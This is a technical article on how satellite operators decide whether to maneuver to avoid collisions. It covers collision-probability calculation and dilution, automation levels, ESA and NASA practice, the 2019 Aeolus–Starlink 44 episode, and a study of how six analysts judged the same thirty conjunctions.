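# Human Decisions and Automated Maneuvers in Satellite Collision Avoidance: Trust, Workload and the Limits of Automation

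## How a collision avoidance decision is made

Satellite collision avoidance means predicting when a satellite will pass dangerously close to another object in orbit and moving the satellite if the risk is high enough. The other object may be a working satellite, a dead one, a spent rocket stage or a fragment of debris. D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025) report in *Space Safety and Sustainability* that more than 42,000 objects larger than ten centimeters were being tracked in June 2025, about 12,000 of them active satellites. Debris typically hits at around 14 kilometers per second, fast enough for a one-centimeter fragment to end a mission.

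No international authority directs satellite traffic. Each operator, the organization that controls a satellite and answers for its maneuvers, makes its own decisions. When two active satellites approach each other, their operators agree on a response directly, often by email. A predicted close approach between two objects is called a conjunction. NASA's handbook of best practices (2026) divides the handling of conjunctions into three steps. Screening finds conjunctions. Risk assessment estimates how likely a collision is and how much damage and debris it would cause. Mitigation lowers the risk, usually by a maneuver. The US military screens for operators around the world but leaves risk assessment and mitigation to them.

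### Tracking, screening and the first warning

The process starts with the Space Surveillance Network, a worldwide set of US military radars and telescopes. Most of these sensors have other duties, so nobody can order a new observation of a particular piece of debris on demand. Each object has a priority category, and each sensor observes the objects on its list as geometry, weather and competing tasks allow. Software uses the observations to compute an orbit for every object, along with a covariance, which describes numerically how uncertain the object's predicted position and velocity are. This uncertainty grows as the prediction extends further ahead, and it tends to be larger for objects that the sensors rarely observe.

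The 19th Space Defense Squadron, a US Space Force unit, then compares the predicted path of each active satellite with the whole catalog, between one and three times a day. Operators supply an ephemeris, a table of their satellite's predicted positions that ideally includes planned maneuvers. NASA recommends that it cover the next seven days for satellites in low orbits. Without it, the software would assume that the satellite never fires its thrusters, and would miss any conjunction that a planned maneuver creates. To screen for conjunctions, the software moves an imaginary volume along the satellite's path and lists every object that enters it. In one NASA study, that volume measured 0.5 kilometers vertically, 17 kilometers along the flight path and 20 kilometers across it.

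The operator receives a conjunction data message (CDM) for each object on the list. This standard message gives both objects' predicted positions and velocities, their covariances and the time of closest approach (TCA). *CAMmary* (Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for designing avoidance maneuvers, describes CDMs as proximity alerts rather than collision warnings. Figures from the European Space Agency (ESA) support this description. Its 2019 article *Automating collision avoidance* reports that a typical satellite in low orbit received hundreds of alerts a week, of which about two needed detailed study by an analyst, the person who assesses a conjunction and recommends or makes the decision.

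A conjunction usually appears about a week before the time of closest approach (TCA). New conjunction data messages (CDMs) then arrive roughly every eight hours, each based on newer tracking data and a shorter prediction period. The analyst therefore watches a series of estimates, and in most cases the risk fades before anyone has to act.

### The probability of collision

The assessment centers on the probability of collision (Pc), the chance that the two objects touch, calculated from their predicted positions and uncertainties. Most encounters are so fast that the objects pass each other in nearly a straight line, so analysts can work in the encounter plane, which is perpendicular to the relative motion. They combine the two position uncertainties into one cloud of possible positions and the two objects' sizes into one disk. Pc is the share of the cloud that falls on the disk.

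When the uncertainty is the same in both directions of the plane and the objects are small compared with it, the calculation shrinks to one line:

Pc = (R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the standard deviation of their combined position uncertainty along each axis of the plane. The formula multiplies the height of a bell-shaped distribution at distance d, exp(−d²/2σ²)/(2πσ²), by the area of the disk, πR². *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the same approximation that allows unequal uncertainties.

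Take two objects with a combined radius of 10 meters and a predicted miss distance of 200 meters, and vary only the uncertainty.

| σ | Pc | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | about 7 in a million | below |
| 200 m | about 8 in 10,000 | above |
| 2,000 m | about 1 in 100,000 | below |

The last column gives a comparison with the usual maneuver threshold, the Pc above which an operator plans or performs an avoidance maneuver. NASA recommends 1 in 10,000. *Analytical framework for space debris collision avoidance maneuver design* (Gonzalo, Colombo and Di Lizia, 2020) reports that ESA used the same value in 2013 as its reference for opening the decision process. Lowering the threshold reduces the risk an operator accepts but uses more fuel and staff time. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a conventional compromise that operators have broadly adopted, though SpaceX's Starlink satellites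 maneuver at 1 in 1,000,000.

Newman (2025) explains in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* that NASA and the US Department of Defense can be expected to calculate different Pc values for the same close approach because they use different data, and that neither value is wrong. According to a NASA presentation on the flat-plane method, the method will probably understate the risk when two objects drift past each other slowly or along curved paths.

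### Dilution

In the table, Pc falls below the threshold for two opposite reasons. At σ = 50 meters, the analyst knows well where both objects will be, and a miss of 200 meters is four standard deviations, so a collision is very unlikely. At σ = 2,000 meters, the analyst hardly knows where they will be, and the possible positions are spread over such a large area that little of the probability falls on any one disk 10 meters in radius.

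This fall in calculated Pc is called dilution. It results from poorer data, not a safer encounter, and begins once σ passes the value at which Pc peaks. *An analysis tool for collision avoidance manoeuvres using aerodynamic drag* (2023) gives that value as σ = d/√2 for the equal-uncertainty case. In this example, the peak is at 141 meters, where Pc is about 9 in 10,000. Pc exceeds the threshold only when σ is between roughly 65 and 690 meters.

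*Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) compares the problem to two cars in a large parking lot. An observer who knows that the cars are near opposite edges can be confident that they are not side by side. If the observer knows only that both are somewhere in the lot, they will still think it unlikely that the cars are side by side, but might find them next to each other after a better look.

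Dilution also affects how a warning develops. A week before TCA, the covariance is large and Pc is low. As tracking improves, the covariance shrinks and Pc climbs toward its peak, then drops steeply if the objects are going to miss. The table, read from the bottom row up, shows an idealized history of one harmless conjunction, with a false alarm in the middle. Real histories are less smooth because each update also changes the predicted miss distance.

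Statisticians disagree about what dilution means for Pc. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, attribute the problem to the kind of uncertainty involved. If satellites moved at random, a wider spread would make a collision less likely. But the objects are on definite paths, and the spread in a covariance reflects what the observer does not know about them. *Space Oddity?* (2021) argues that there is no paradox, because the computed Pc is an estimate and estimates depend on the quality of their data. The second view is statistically sound, but analysts still cannot tell from Pc alone whether a low value reflects good data or bad.

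One remedy is to calculate how high Pc could go if better tracking shrank the covariance. The software shrinks the covariance step by step until Pc peaks, then compares that maximum with the threshold. Satcat, a commercial service, describes such a function in its documentation, *Pc Dilution*. Its software identifies high-uncertainty conjunctions and shows the maximum Pc beside the ordinary value. In the example above, this rule would change the 2,000-meter case from a "no" to a "yes."

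Hejduk and colleagues, working for the NASA program that assesses conjunctions for the agency's uncrewed spacecraft, tested how many more conjunctions that caution would flag. They examined about 11,000 past conjunctions of twelve NASA satellites near 700 kilometers altitude. Among those affected by dilution, 48 exceeded the threshold on ordinary Pc two days before TCA, and 95 did on maximum Pc. A stricter rule, requiring the 95 percent uncertainty ellipse to stay clear of the disk, flagged 364. They concluded that operators should treat a diluted Pc like any other and maneuver only on positive evidence of danger. Maneuvers carry their own risks, such as a stuck thruster, and the team estimated that about 95 percent of the objects large enough to destroy a satellite were too small to track anyway.

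That argument is about workload and consistency. It does not show that the diluted cases are safe, and the paper's decision table marks them "no conclusion." NASA's current handbook keeps Pc as the main measure but adds that analysts should confirm the data are good enough to act on and should pursue a maneuver whenever the predicted miss distance is smaller than the combined radius.

### The go/no-go decision and the cost of waiting

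The analyst must eventually make the go/no-go decision, which is whether to maneuver for a given conjunction. Ravi, Frueh and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, found that the last CDM their five participating organizations consider arrives between 12 and 48 hours before TCA. Clear cases need little thought, but experienced analysts often disagree when the Pc jumps between messages or hovers at the threshold, or when the data look wrong.

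Operators get better data by waiting. In the NASA sample, the number of dilution-region events above the threshold fell from 59 at three days before TCA to 33 at one day, so an operator who waited would have avoided many maneuvers. But waiting also makes each remaining maneuver larger.

The usual avoidance burn points along the satellite's direction of travel. A small increase in speed, Δv, lifts the satellite into a slightly larger orbit, which takes longer to complete, so the satellite arrives late at the predicted meeting point. In a near-circular orbit of radius a, where the satellite circles at angular speed n, the burn raises the average radius by 2Δv/n. The larger orbit lowers the angular speed by 3Δv/a. After a time t the satellite has therefore fallen behind by about

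3 · Δv · t

A burn of 1 centimeter per second made 12 hours before TCA shifts the satellite by about 1.3 kilometers. The same burn made three hours before TCA shifts it by about 320 meters.

NASA advises operators to bring Pc down to about 3 in a million, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold, because larger reductions add little to a satellite's lifetime safety. In the earlier example, with σ at 200 meters, that means increasing the miss distance from 200 meters to about 690. If the whole shift points away from the other object, the satellite needs a burn of 4 millimeters per second 12 hours before closest approach, or 15 millimeters per second three hours before. These are best cases, because only the part of the shift that lies in the encounter plane increases the miss distance, and that part is small in a nearly head-on encounter.

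Acting very early also has a drawback. Gonzalo and colleagues show that at long lead times the uncertainty grows along the same axis as the shift, which limits how far an early burn can reduce Pc. Ferrara and colleagues trained software to choose when to burn and compared it with a fixed rule of maneuvering 24 hours before TCA. On historical conjunctions the software used less propellant per maneuver but more in total, while on synthetic ones it used less by both measures. The case for maneuvering early is therefore still unsettled. NASA offers no general rule and notes that staffing at the later hour often determines the choice.

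### From decision to burn

After a "go," engineers choose the maneuver's time, direction and size to lower Pc enough while using little fuel. Avoiding one object can put the satellite in the path of another, so the operator sends the screening unit an ephemeris that includes the planned burn and waits for new CDMs. NASA requires that no other conjunction have a Pc above 1 in 10,000. Routine screening runs every eight hours, and results for a file that just misses a run can take up to 16 hours. Unless the operator requests a special run, this wait can take up much of the time available.

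If the other object is an active satellite, the two operators must also agree which of them will move, because two sensible maneuvers planned separately can put the satellites on a collision course. The other satellite must stay on its published path until the time of closest approach has passed. Controllers then upload the commands while the maneuvering satellite is in contact with a ground station, and it fires its thrusters at the programmed time. If the burn fails, the operator needs to publish a corrected ephemeris quickly, since others may be planning around the old one.

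At most operators, software does the calculations, while people start the tools, judge the results and carry them to the next stage. This division is consistent with two accounts that differ on how much is automated. Ravi and colleagues describe most of the process as automated: the screening, the projection of orbits and covariances to TCA, the calculation of Pc and the optimization of the maneuver. Pavanello and colleagues write that operators have always analyzed CDMs and planned, uploaded and executed maneuvers by hand. SpaceX is an exception to the second account, because it lets software make the go/no-go decision by comparing Pc with a threshold.

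### Four ways to divide authority

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in the chapter *Automation* (2003) of its human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system performing on its own a function that a person used to perform. A system can automate some functions and not others, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) built a widely used framework on this idea in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They distinguished gathering information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and gave each its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic. In collision avoidance, these functions correspond to tracking and screening, the calculation of Pc, the go/no-go decision, and the upload and burn. A typical operator has automated much of the first two functions but much less of the third.

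For the decision to maneuver, four modes of authority cover the main possibilities.

| Mode | What the software does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | informs the analyst | no maneuver |
| Approval | proposes a maneuver that a person must approve | no maneuver |
| Veto | maneuvers unless a person stops it | the maneuver goes ahead |
| Automatic | maneuvers without asking | the maneuver goes ahead |

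The greatest change comes between approval and veto. If an analyst is asleep, busy or undecided, the burn does not happen in approval mode but goes ahead in veto mode. A veto is of little use unless the warning arrives early enough for someone to study it. Designers can provide for an override in any mode, which lets a human reject, change or switch off what the software would do. NASA asks that every automated system let its controllers pause or abort a planned maneuver, whether a computer on the ground or on the satellite planned it.

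Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work instead of merely replacing it. Software that filters hundreds of alerts down to two reduces an analyst's workload, meaning the demand on their time and attention, but those two alerts are likely to be the difficult ones and may arrive at night. An analyst who has to approve every proposal can also end up with more to check than before.

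Trust in a system is calibrated when people rely on it as much as its reliability in the situation justifies. Trust can be too high, or too low, as when an analyst who has seen dozens of warnings fade begins to discount the next one. Software may handle well-tracked objects well and poorly tracked ones badly, so a single level of trust for all conjunctions would be wrong for some of them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, or to miss what it does not flag. The 2,000-meter case in the table can lead to this error. An analyst who closes the file because the Pc is below the threshold, without checking the covariance, mistakes a lack of information for evidence of safety, even though every number on the screen is correct.

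## ESA's on-call analysts and the Aeolus maneuver of 2019

At ESA and NASA, software processes the conjunction data messages (CDMs) and calculates the probability of collision (Pc), but people decide whether to maneuver. The outcome depends on the analyst, the team that flies the satellite and, if the other object is also a working satellite, a reply from someone at another organization.

### From hundreds of alerts to one maneuver

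According to ESA's figures from 2019, few warnings led to action. *Automating collision avoidance* reports that, out of hundreds of alerts per satellite, about two a week reached an analyst, and each took hours to study. That is about a hundred studies a year, and ESA maneuvered each satellite somewhat more than once a year on average, so roughly one study in a hundred ended with a burn. The analyst could not know at the start which ones would.

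A maneuver required work from several teams, interrupted observations or communications, and often used scarce fuel. ESA (2019) attributed 90 percent of its avoidance maneuvers to debris and dead satellites, which have no operator to consult.

According to the German Aerospace Center's page *Collision avoidance*, the US military generated about 600,000 CDMs a day in 2023, three times as many as in 2020. Divided among the roughly 12,000 satellites active in mid-2025, that is about 350 a week per satellite, and the true average for 2023 was higher because fewer satellites were flying. Each analyst's workload need not have tripled, because more satellites share the total and a single conjunction produces many messages.

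ESA (2025) reports that the number of events triggering avoidance procedures rises every year, especially in low orbits. In April 2025, Schaus, Weber and colleagues wrote in *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC* that more missions, more tracking suppliers and extra screenings against other operators' ephemerides add to the load. They did not update the figure of two studies per satellite per week. It is probably higher now, but how much higher is unclear.

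### How ESA's analysts work

ESA's Space Debris Office, in Darmstadt, Germany, has supported satellite operations for about 20 years. Its software calculates Pc twice for each conjunction, first from the CDM alone and then with ESA's own orbit for its satellite, which is often better. If the result exceeds a reaction threshold, the software prepares a maneuver plan. The analyst can view a plot of Pc against the size of the burn, usually for a burn half an orbit before the time of closest approach (TCA).

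The difficult cases involve more than one conjunction, sometimes because the same object passes the satellite again. Analysts have traditionally designed a maneuver to avoid the most dangerous conjunction, checked the others, and started again if one had become too risky. Schaus and colleagues want software that optimizes a maneuver for several conjunctions at once.

Since January 2022, a dedicated team has handled collision avoidance for the Sentinel satellites that ESA operates for Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation program. Automated alerts go to the team's on-call phone. When a team member escalates a conjunction, a script opens a ticket listing the objects and the time of closest approach, and the analyst later adds a short report on what happened and what the team can learn from it. Newcomers must pass a theory test and a simulated exercise before ESA certifies them.

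This team's decisions involve more than reading Pc values, as the retirement of Sentinel-1B shows. After the satellite's payload failed, ESA lowered its orbit with two batches of burns a week, each batch slowing it by 210 centimeters per second. The planners assumed an uncertainty of 1.5 percent, or about 3 centimeters per second. By the 3 · Δv · t rule, an error of that size moves the satellite about 8 kilometers along its path in a day, which matches the drift Schaus and colleagues give. Conjunctions that looked harmless before a batch could therefore become dangerous after it.

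Adding the burn's uncertainty to the covariance also diluted the calculated Pc, so some risky conjunctions appeared safe until the burn was over. The team responded with a worst-case analysis that shifted the satellite's predicted position and rescaled its covariance, within limits taken from past predictions, to find the highest plausible Pc.

Analysts ran this check on Monday and Wednesday mornings, just before each go/no-go decision. If they found a problem, they first tried changing the time of the burns, because that disturbed the mission's long-term plan least, and considered canceling the batch only if that failed. They changed one batch because the check revealed a conjunction they would otherwise have missed. Another time, they warned the flight control team of a risk that never materialized.

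### Who recommends and who decides at NASA

NASA separates the recommendation from the decision more explicitly. Its Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis program (CARA) covers about 80 uncrewed NASA missions. Its own analysts work with the US squadron at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, where they run the screenings. They deliver results for satellites in low orbits three times a day.

NASA's *Training Materials and Documentation* describe an automated tool that processes the data and sends updated trends to the mission. CARA staff then examine by hand the conjunctions they consider high-risk and work out what the mission should do. *Evolution and Implementation of the NASA Robotic Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis Concept* explains that the program revised its procedures after ten years of operation to spend less effort on low-risk events.

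The satellite's operator decides whether to maneuver. A NASA presentation identifies the operator as the mission's management and its flight dynamics and flight operations teams, who also carry out the maneuver. CARA can help them plan it. For human spaceflight, Johnson Space Center assesses the risk, decides and executes the maneuver.

NASA defines a "maneuver commitment point," the latest time an operator can decide to maneuver and still have the maneuver take effect before the objects meet. A mission that needs a day to prepare its commands has to decide earlier, and on poorer data, than one that needs three hours. Faster preparation would therefore give operators better data even if they still made the whole decision themselves.

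### Aeolus and Starlink 44

On September 2, 2019, ESA maneuvered its Aeolus satellite to avoid Starlink 44. It was the first time ESA had maneuvered to avoid a satellite in a large constellation. Aeolus measured winds from an unusually low orbit. Starlink 44 was one of the first 60 satellites in SpaceX's internet constellation, launched that May. Starlink satellites were meant to operate at 550 kilometers, but SpaceX had lowered this one to around 310 kilometers to test its propulsion.

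The US data first indicated a conjunction about a week ahead, with the closest approach at 11:02 UTC on Monday, September 2. ESA's analysts watched the collision probability rise. On Wednesday, August 28, before it reached their threshold of 1 in 10,000, they contacted the Starlink team. The team replied within a day that it had no plans to act. In a statement reported in The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*, SpaceX later explained that the estimate at that stage was 1 in 50,000.

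That estimate was one-fifth of ESA's own threshold, so ESA would not normally have maneuvered on it either. ESA later said the early contact let it plan a maneuver without conflict, because it knew the other satellite would stay on its predicted path.

On Thursday evening the collision probability passed the threshold of 1 in 10,000. ESA prepared a maneuver to raise Aeolus by 350 meters and kept monitoring the risk. By Sunday the probability was around 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold, and ESA made the final decision to carry out the maneuver. Its control center in Germany sent the commands the same day.

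SpaceX's on-call operator did not know of this increase because, according to the company, a bug in its paging system kept the operator from seeing the later messages. The company said it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move. The Space Review reports that SpaceX would have acted at a collision probability of 1 in 1,000. If that is right, SpaceX's threshold was ten times ESA's, and for a while the probability was high enough for ESA to order a maneuver but not for SpaceX.

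Aeolus fired its thrusters at 10:14, 10:17 and 10:18 on Monday morning, about half an orbit before TCA. A burn along the direction of travel raises a near-circular orbit most on the opposite side of the Earth, by 4Δv/n, where Δv is the change in speed and n is the satellite's angular speed. At this altitude, raising the orbit by 350 meters requires a total Δv of roughly 10 centimeters per second. About half an hour after the predicted encounter, Aeolus made contact as planned, and its scientific data continued to arrive.

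SpaceX declined to maneuver when the estimated collision risk was low and, by its own account, never saw the messages that might have changed its answer. This chronology does not support an early Forbes report, repeated in The Engineer's *ESA satellite narrowly avoids SpaceX collision*, that SpaceX had "refused" to move its satellite and so forced ESA to act. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said that "no one was at fault."

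SpaceX is the only source for the paging bug explanation and for the claim that its operator would have coordinated. ESA's account confirms the first reply and the rising risk but does not mention the bug. Rolf Densing, ESA's director of operations, was more critical than Krag. In April 2021 he called the event a close call in which coordination "did not work very well," SpaceNews reported, but added that SpaceX had since been very cooperative.

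The event also provides little evidence about automated avoidance. SpaceX already had software that let Starlink satellites maneuver by themselves, but it used the software only on satellites in their operational orbits and had therefore disabled it on Starlink 44. This left people responsible for the decision on both sides. The automation that failed was a tool for getting messages to a person, who was not alerted to the failure.

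A late, uncoordinated maneuver by SpaceX could have been worse than its silence, because ESA had planned its burn on the assumption that Starlink 44 would not move. If SpaceX had discovered the messages on Sunday night and raised the satellite without calling ESA, both satellites might have climbed. Krag concluded that operators needed agreed communication protocols and more automation, and ESA used the event to promote its own automation program, later named CREAM.

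### Nights, bursts and quiet weeks

Screening does not follow office hours, so any analyst will receive some results at night. NASA tells operators to list a contact who is available at any hour, partly because the other operator may be in a distant time zone. The Aeolus conjunction fell on the US Labor Day holiday, which David Goldstein of SpaceX later named as one of the contributing factors.

Alerts also come unevenly. Suppose one satellite produces an average of two serious alerts a week, each independent of the others. About one week in seven would bring none, and about as many would bring four or more. Real alerts probably cluster more than this, because the same object can return and a planned burn can create several new conjunctions. A team sized for the average week will therefore sometimes be too small, but staffing for the worst week would often leave analysts with little to do.

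Too little work and too much can both cause mistakes. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021), in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*, describe shifts in which operators handle only routine satellite contacts, and warn that boredom can cause people to miss things they should act on. As an example of overload, they cite the 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the blast, 87 percent of them marked high priority. An industry guideline recommends giving that label to only 5 percent of alarms. ESA's two alerts out of hundreds would be well within that limit.

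Heinrich and colleagues wrote their review partly because they found so little research on satellite operators. Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues, in *Human Factors for Space Operators*, a 2025 paper from the US research organization MITRE, try to fill the gap with findings from air traffic control and similar work. They argue that both jobs combine continuous watch, dependence on technology and sharp changes in workload. The evidence they cite comes from elsewhere:

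| Finding | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Alertness is lowest at roughly 3 to 5 in the morning, with a second dip 12 hours later | US aviation guidance on fatigue |
| Fatigue slows reactions and thinking, causes lapses of attention and weakens awareness of the situation | US aviation guidance on fatigue |
| Performance declines with time on the same task, and monotonous or partly automated work is especially tiring | psychological research and a simulated air traffic control task |
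| Radar operators detect fewer signals the longer they watch | military radar crews in the Second World War |

The first two findings, and the air traffic control part of the third, are based only on aviation. None of the four findings is based on measurements of people handling conjunctions. The paper's warning that people become complacent when they only supervise automation is also an argument carried over from aviation.

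Some of this should still apply to satellite analysts, because the daily rhythm of alertness is biological. An analyst who answers the phone at four in the morning is likely to reason more slowly than at ten. But an air traffic controller may have seconds to notice a conflict, and the aviation guidance counts a reaction slower than half a second as a lapse. Satellite analysts usually have hours to respond to a conjunction, so a half-second delay hardly matters, though failing to question a suspicious covariance might. Analysts on call may also sleep until the phone rings, so their problem is becoming alert quickly rather than staying attentive. How often either problem leads to a wrong go/no-go decision is unknown.

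Stilwell and colleagues want organizations to manage fatigue as a safety risk instead of leaving it to each employee, and they propose common training and an international system for sharing anonymous safety reports. ESA's Sentinel team already has small-scale versions of the training and reporting in its certification and its reports on escalated events. But the paper goes too far when it attributes collisions to people who fail to coordinate. In the Aeolus case, people on both sides had begun to coordinate before faulty software interrupted them.

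### What filtering can remove

Much of the routine work needs no human judgment. Software can discard distant conjunctions, recalculate Pc with each new message, open tickets and draft monthly reports. It could also take over most of the trial and error in designing a burn that avoids several objects. ESA's older system automated much of this, but Funke, Schaus and colleagues (2024) report in *Upgrade of ESA's collision avoidance system at ESOC* that its patchwork of scripts had become hard to maintain and required considerable training. Schaus and colleagues, who helped build the replacement, say it greatly reduced the workload during the Sentinel-2C launch in 2024, but they give no measurements.

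ESA would have had to deal with the Aeolus case even with better filtering, because the danger was real by ESA's own standard and somebody had to find out what SpaceX, the other satellite's operator, intended to do. Francesca Letizia, an engineer in ESA's Space Debris Office, asked at a conference that month whether emails and late-night calls could still work with thousands more satellites. According to NASA's handbook, individual contact is unlikely to scale, and operators will probably need an automated way to exchange their plans.

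Such an exchange could deliver messages more reliably, but the operators would still have to agree on who moves. The one that moves uses fuel and may lose scientific data. Steph Earle, who led space traffic work at the US Federal Aviation Administration, argued in 2019 that the two operators should decide who moves case by case, since a fixed rule might pick the less efficient maneuver. A rule would avoid calls at night but would waste some fuel.

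Mission constraints are also hard to handle by filtering. The Sentinel-1B team could move a batch of burns because it knew what else the flight controllers had planned. Planning software can account for such constraints once someone has entered them, but the mission team still has to decide which observations it is willing to lose.

The operator also remains responsible, including for the filter. Whoever sets its threshold decides in advance which conjunctions no analyst will study. ESA wrote to SpaceX on Wednesday because the collision probability was rising, more than a day before it crossed 1 in 10,000. A filter that showed analysts only conjunctions above that line would have hidden the case until Thursday evening, and ESA would have first contacted SpaceX just before a holiday weekend.

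## Six analysts judging the same thirty conjunctions

In the Aeolus case, ESA and SpaceX were working from different estimates of the risk. Ravi and colleagues tested how far analysts agree when they see the same data. They asked six professional analysts for a go/no-go decision on each of 30 conjunctions. The analysts came from ESA, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the Korea Aerospace Research Institute, the Spanish company GMV and the US satellite company HawkEye 360. One analyst wanted to maneuver in 17 cases and another in only one.

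The team wanted to know whether software could take over the decision. That raises the question of whose decisions the software should copy.

### Thirty borderline cases

The conjunctions came from real warnings that ESA released for a machine-learning competition in 2019. Ravi and colleagues made them more dangerous by changing the assumed size of the objects, which raised the probability of collision (Pc), and by cutting 0.6 days from the time left before closest approach. They were most interested in cases that needed human judgment, where Pc or the miss distance was near a commonly used threshold or the values followed an odd trend.

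Each analyst received the full series of conjunction data messages (CDMs) and a summary of how the main values had changed. The last message came at least 1.5 days before the time of closest approach (TCA), and the analysts had to decide from the information they had by then. They also had to assume that the other object could not maneuver and that they could not combine an avoidance burn with a scheduled one. These assumptions removed the coordination problem that ESA faced with Aeolus and much of the planning freedom that the Sentinel-1B team relied on.

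For each conjunction, the analysts recorded how critical it seemed, whether the decision was easy, their reasons, and how much each value in the messages had mattered.

A separate survey covered each organization's usual practice. Each of the five organizations employed two to seven analysts, and three had someone on call around the clock. One used a Pc threshold of 1 in 1,000 and the others used 1 in 10,000. Four wanted an automated decision process as soon as possible, and the fifth thought it would be useful later.

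Three organizations said automation was possible because the decision is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always lead to the same answer. The other two said "maybe," and saw software as a filter or a second opinion. The respondents also listed obstacles: some factors in maneuver planning are hard to quantify, designers may not foresee every unusual case, and nobody has automated coordination with other spacecraft. Some expected people to keep supervising for the foreseeable future because errors have such severe consequences.

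### How often the analysts agreed

Analysts 1 to 6 chose "go" in 17, 9, 14, 11, 5 and 1 of the 30 conjunctions. All six agreed on three conjunctions. Pairs of analysts agreed on 37 to 87 percent of them.

These percentages can mislead because two analysts who rarely maneuver will agree most of the time, regardless of which conjunctions they judge. Ravi and colleagues published the agreement for five of the 15 possible pairs. Those figures and the analysts' "go" counts together give the number of "go" decisions each pair shared. The last column below gives the agreement expected if each analyst had assigned the same number of "go" decisions at random.

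| Analysts | "Go" decisions | Shared "go" decisions | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 5 and 1 | 1 | 87% | 81% |
| 4 and 5 | 11 and 5 | 5 | 80% | 59% |
| 1 and 5 | 17 and 5 | 2 | 40% | 46% |
| 1 and 6 | 17 and 1 | 0 | 40% | 44% |
| 3 and 4 | 14 and 11 | 3 | 37% | 51% |

The highest agreement figure, for Analysts 5 and 6, means less than it seems to because they agreed mainly on when not to maneuver. The agreement between Analysts 4 and 5 is more meaningful because Analyst 4 chose "go" in every case where Analyst 5 did. Analysts 3 and 4 maneuvered about equally often but mostly picked different conjunctions. Their agreement was below chance, but this could easily be random variation, since there were only 30 cases and theirs was the lowest agreement of the 15 pairs.

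The fourth row shows that the analysts differed in more than caution. Analyst 1 chose to maneuver in 17 conjunctions but rejected the only maneuver that Analyst 6 wanted. If the analysts had ranked the conjunctions in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line, Analyst 1's 17 maneuvers would have included that one. The six therefore never all agreed to maneuver, and their three unanimous decisions were all "no-go."

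Analysts could not always tell which cases were controversial. More than half of them marked six of the conjunctions as easy or uncritical. The analysts reached a clear majority on five of these conjunctions but split three to three on the other, which most had called easy.

Different thresholds explain only part of the spread. Analyst 6 used a threshold of 1 in 1,000, which accounts for much of that analyst's reluctance to maneuver. The other five analysts still made anywhere from 5 to 17 "go" decisions each.

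The study probably overstates everyday disagreement because the team picked difficult cases. It also cannot separate an organization's rules from an individual's judgment, since one organization supplied two analysts and the others only one each. Ravi and colleagues suspect that analysts would sometimes contradict themselves on borderline cases, but no analyst judged the same conjunction twice, so they could not measure how often.

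### Opposite responses to poor data

All six analysts ranked Pc first or second in importance. Analysts 2 and 3 put miss distance first. Several also paid close attention to radial separation, the difference in height between the two objects. A satellite's position is usually least certain along its path, so a reliable difference in height protects it even if one of the objects arrives early or late.

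The analysts differed most over data that were unstable or uncertain. Analyst 1 would maneuver after a sudden rise in Pc, even if it was still below the threshold. Analyst 2 saw an inconsistent miss distance as a reason not to maneuver, and Analyst 3 saw unreliable uncertainties the same way. Analyst 4 chose to maneuver when Pc was near the threshold and the uncertainty along the path was large, while Analyst 2 listed high covariance among the reasons not to.

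Analyst 5 saw a chance that better tracking would raise Pc as a reason to maneuver, but saw a highly diluted Pc as a reason not to, because avoiding such a large region of possible positions would take a lot of fuel.

Both responses to bad data are defensible. An analyst who maneuvers treats the missing information as a danger nobody has ruled out, while one who holds back wants positive evidence of danger first, as Hejduk and colleagues recommended for diluted cases at NASA. The disagreement is about what to do when the inputs are poor, so a more accurate formula for Pc would not settle it.

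Some of the stated reasons would be hard to program. Analyst 1 gave a Pc "close to threshold but unstable" as a reason for "go" and a Pc close to the threshold with an unreliable trend as a reason for "no-go." The analyst may well have seen a difference between these patterns on the screen, but a programmer could not identify it from the descriptions. This weakens the claim by three of the organizations that the decision is deterministic.

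Analyst 1 also chose "no-go" when there was still plenty of time before closest approach. In practice, that answer means "not yet," because an analyst with a day and a half left can often wait for another message. The survey offered only two options, so some of the apparent disagreement about whether to maneuver may have been disagreement about when to decide.

### Combining the six judgments

Ravi and colleagues tried to merge the decisions using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that lets each source leave part of its belief undecided. If an analyst chose "go" and called the case very critical and easy, the team assigned 0.95 to "go" and left 0.05 undecided. For a "go" on a case the analyst called only potentially critical, the split was 0.6 and 0.4. A "no-go" received at least 0.75, and 0.95 whenever the analyst thought no maneuver was needed.

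To combine two analysts' judgments, the method multiplies their beliefs, discards the part where they contradict each other and rescales the rest. Suppose one analyst gives 0.6 to "go" and another gives 0.95 to "no-go," and each leaves the remainder undecided. The contradictory part is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, which leaves 0.43. Of this, 0.38 supports "no-go," 0.03 supports "go" and 0.02 is undecided. After rescaling, "no-go" has 88 percent of the belief and "go" has 7 percent.

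The chosen weights therefore favor "no-go." An analyst who ordered a maneuver for a potentially critical case had less influence than one who hesitated and then decided against maneuvering.

With all six analysts, the method produced two "go" decisions, 26 "no-go" decisions and two ties. Without Analyst 6, it produced six "go" and 24 "no-go" decisions. Removing one person tripled the number of maneuvers, though both totals were below the average of 9.5 for individual analysts. Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent, which is doubtful for analysts who read the same messages and mostly use the same threshold.

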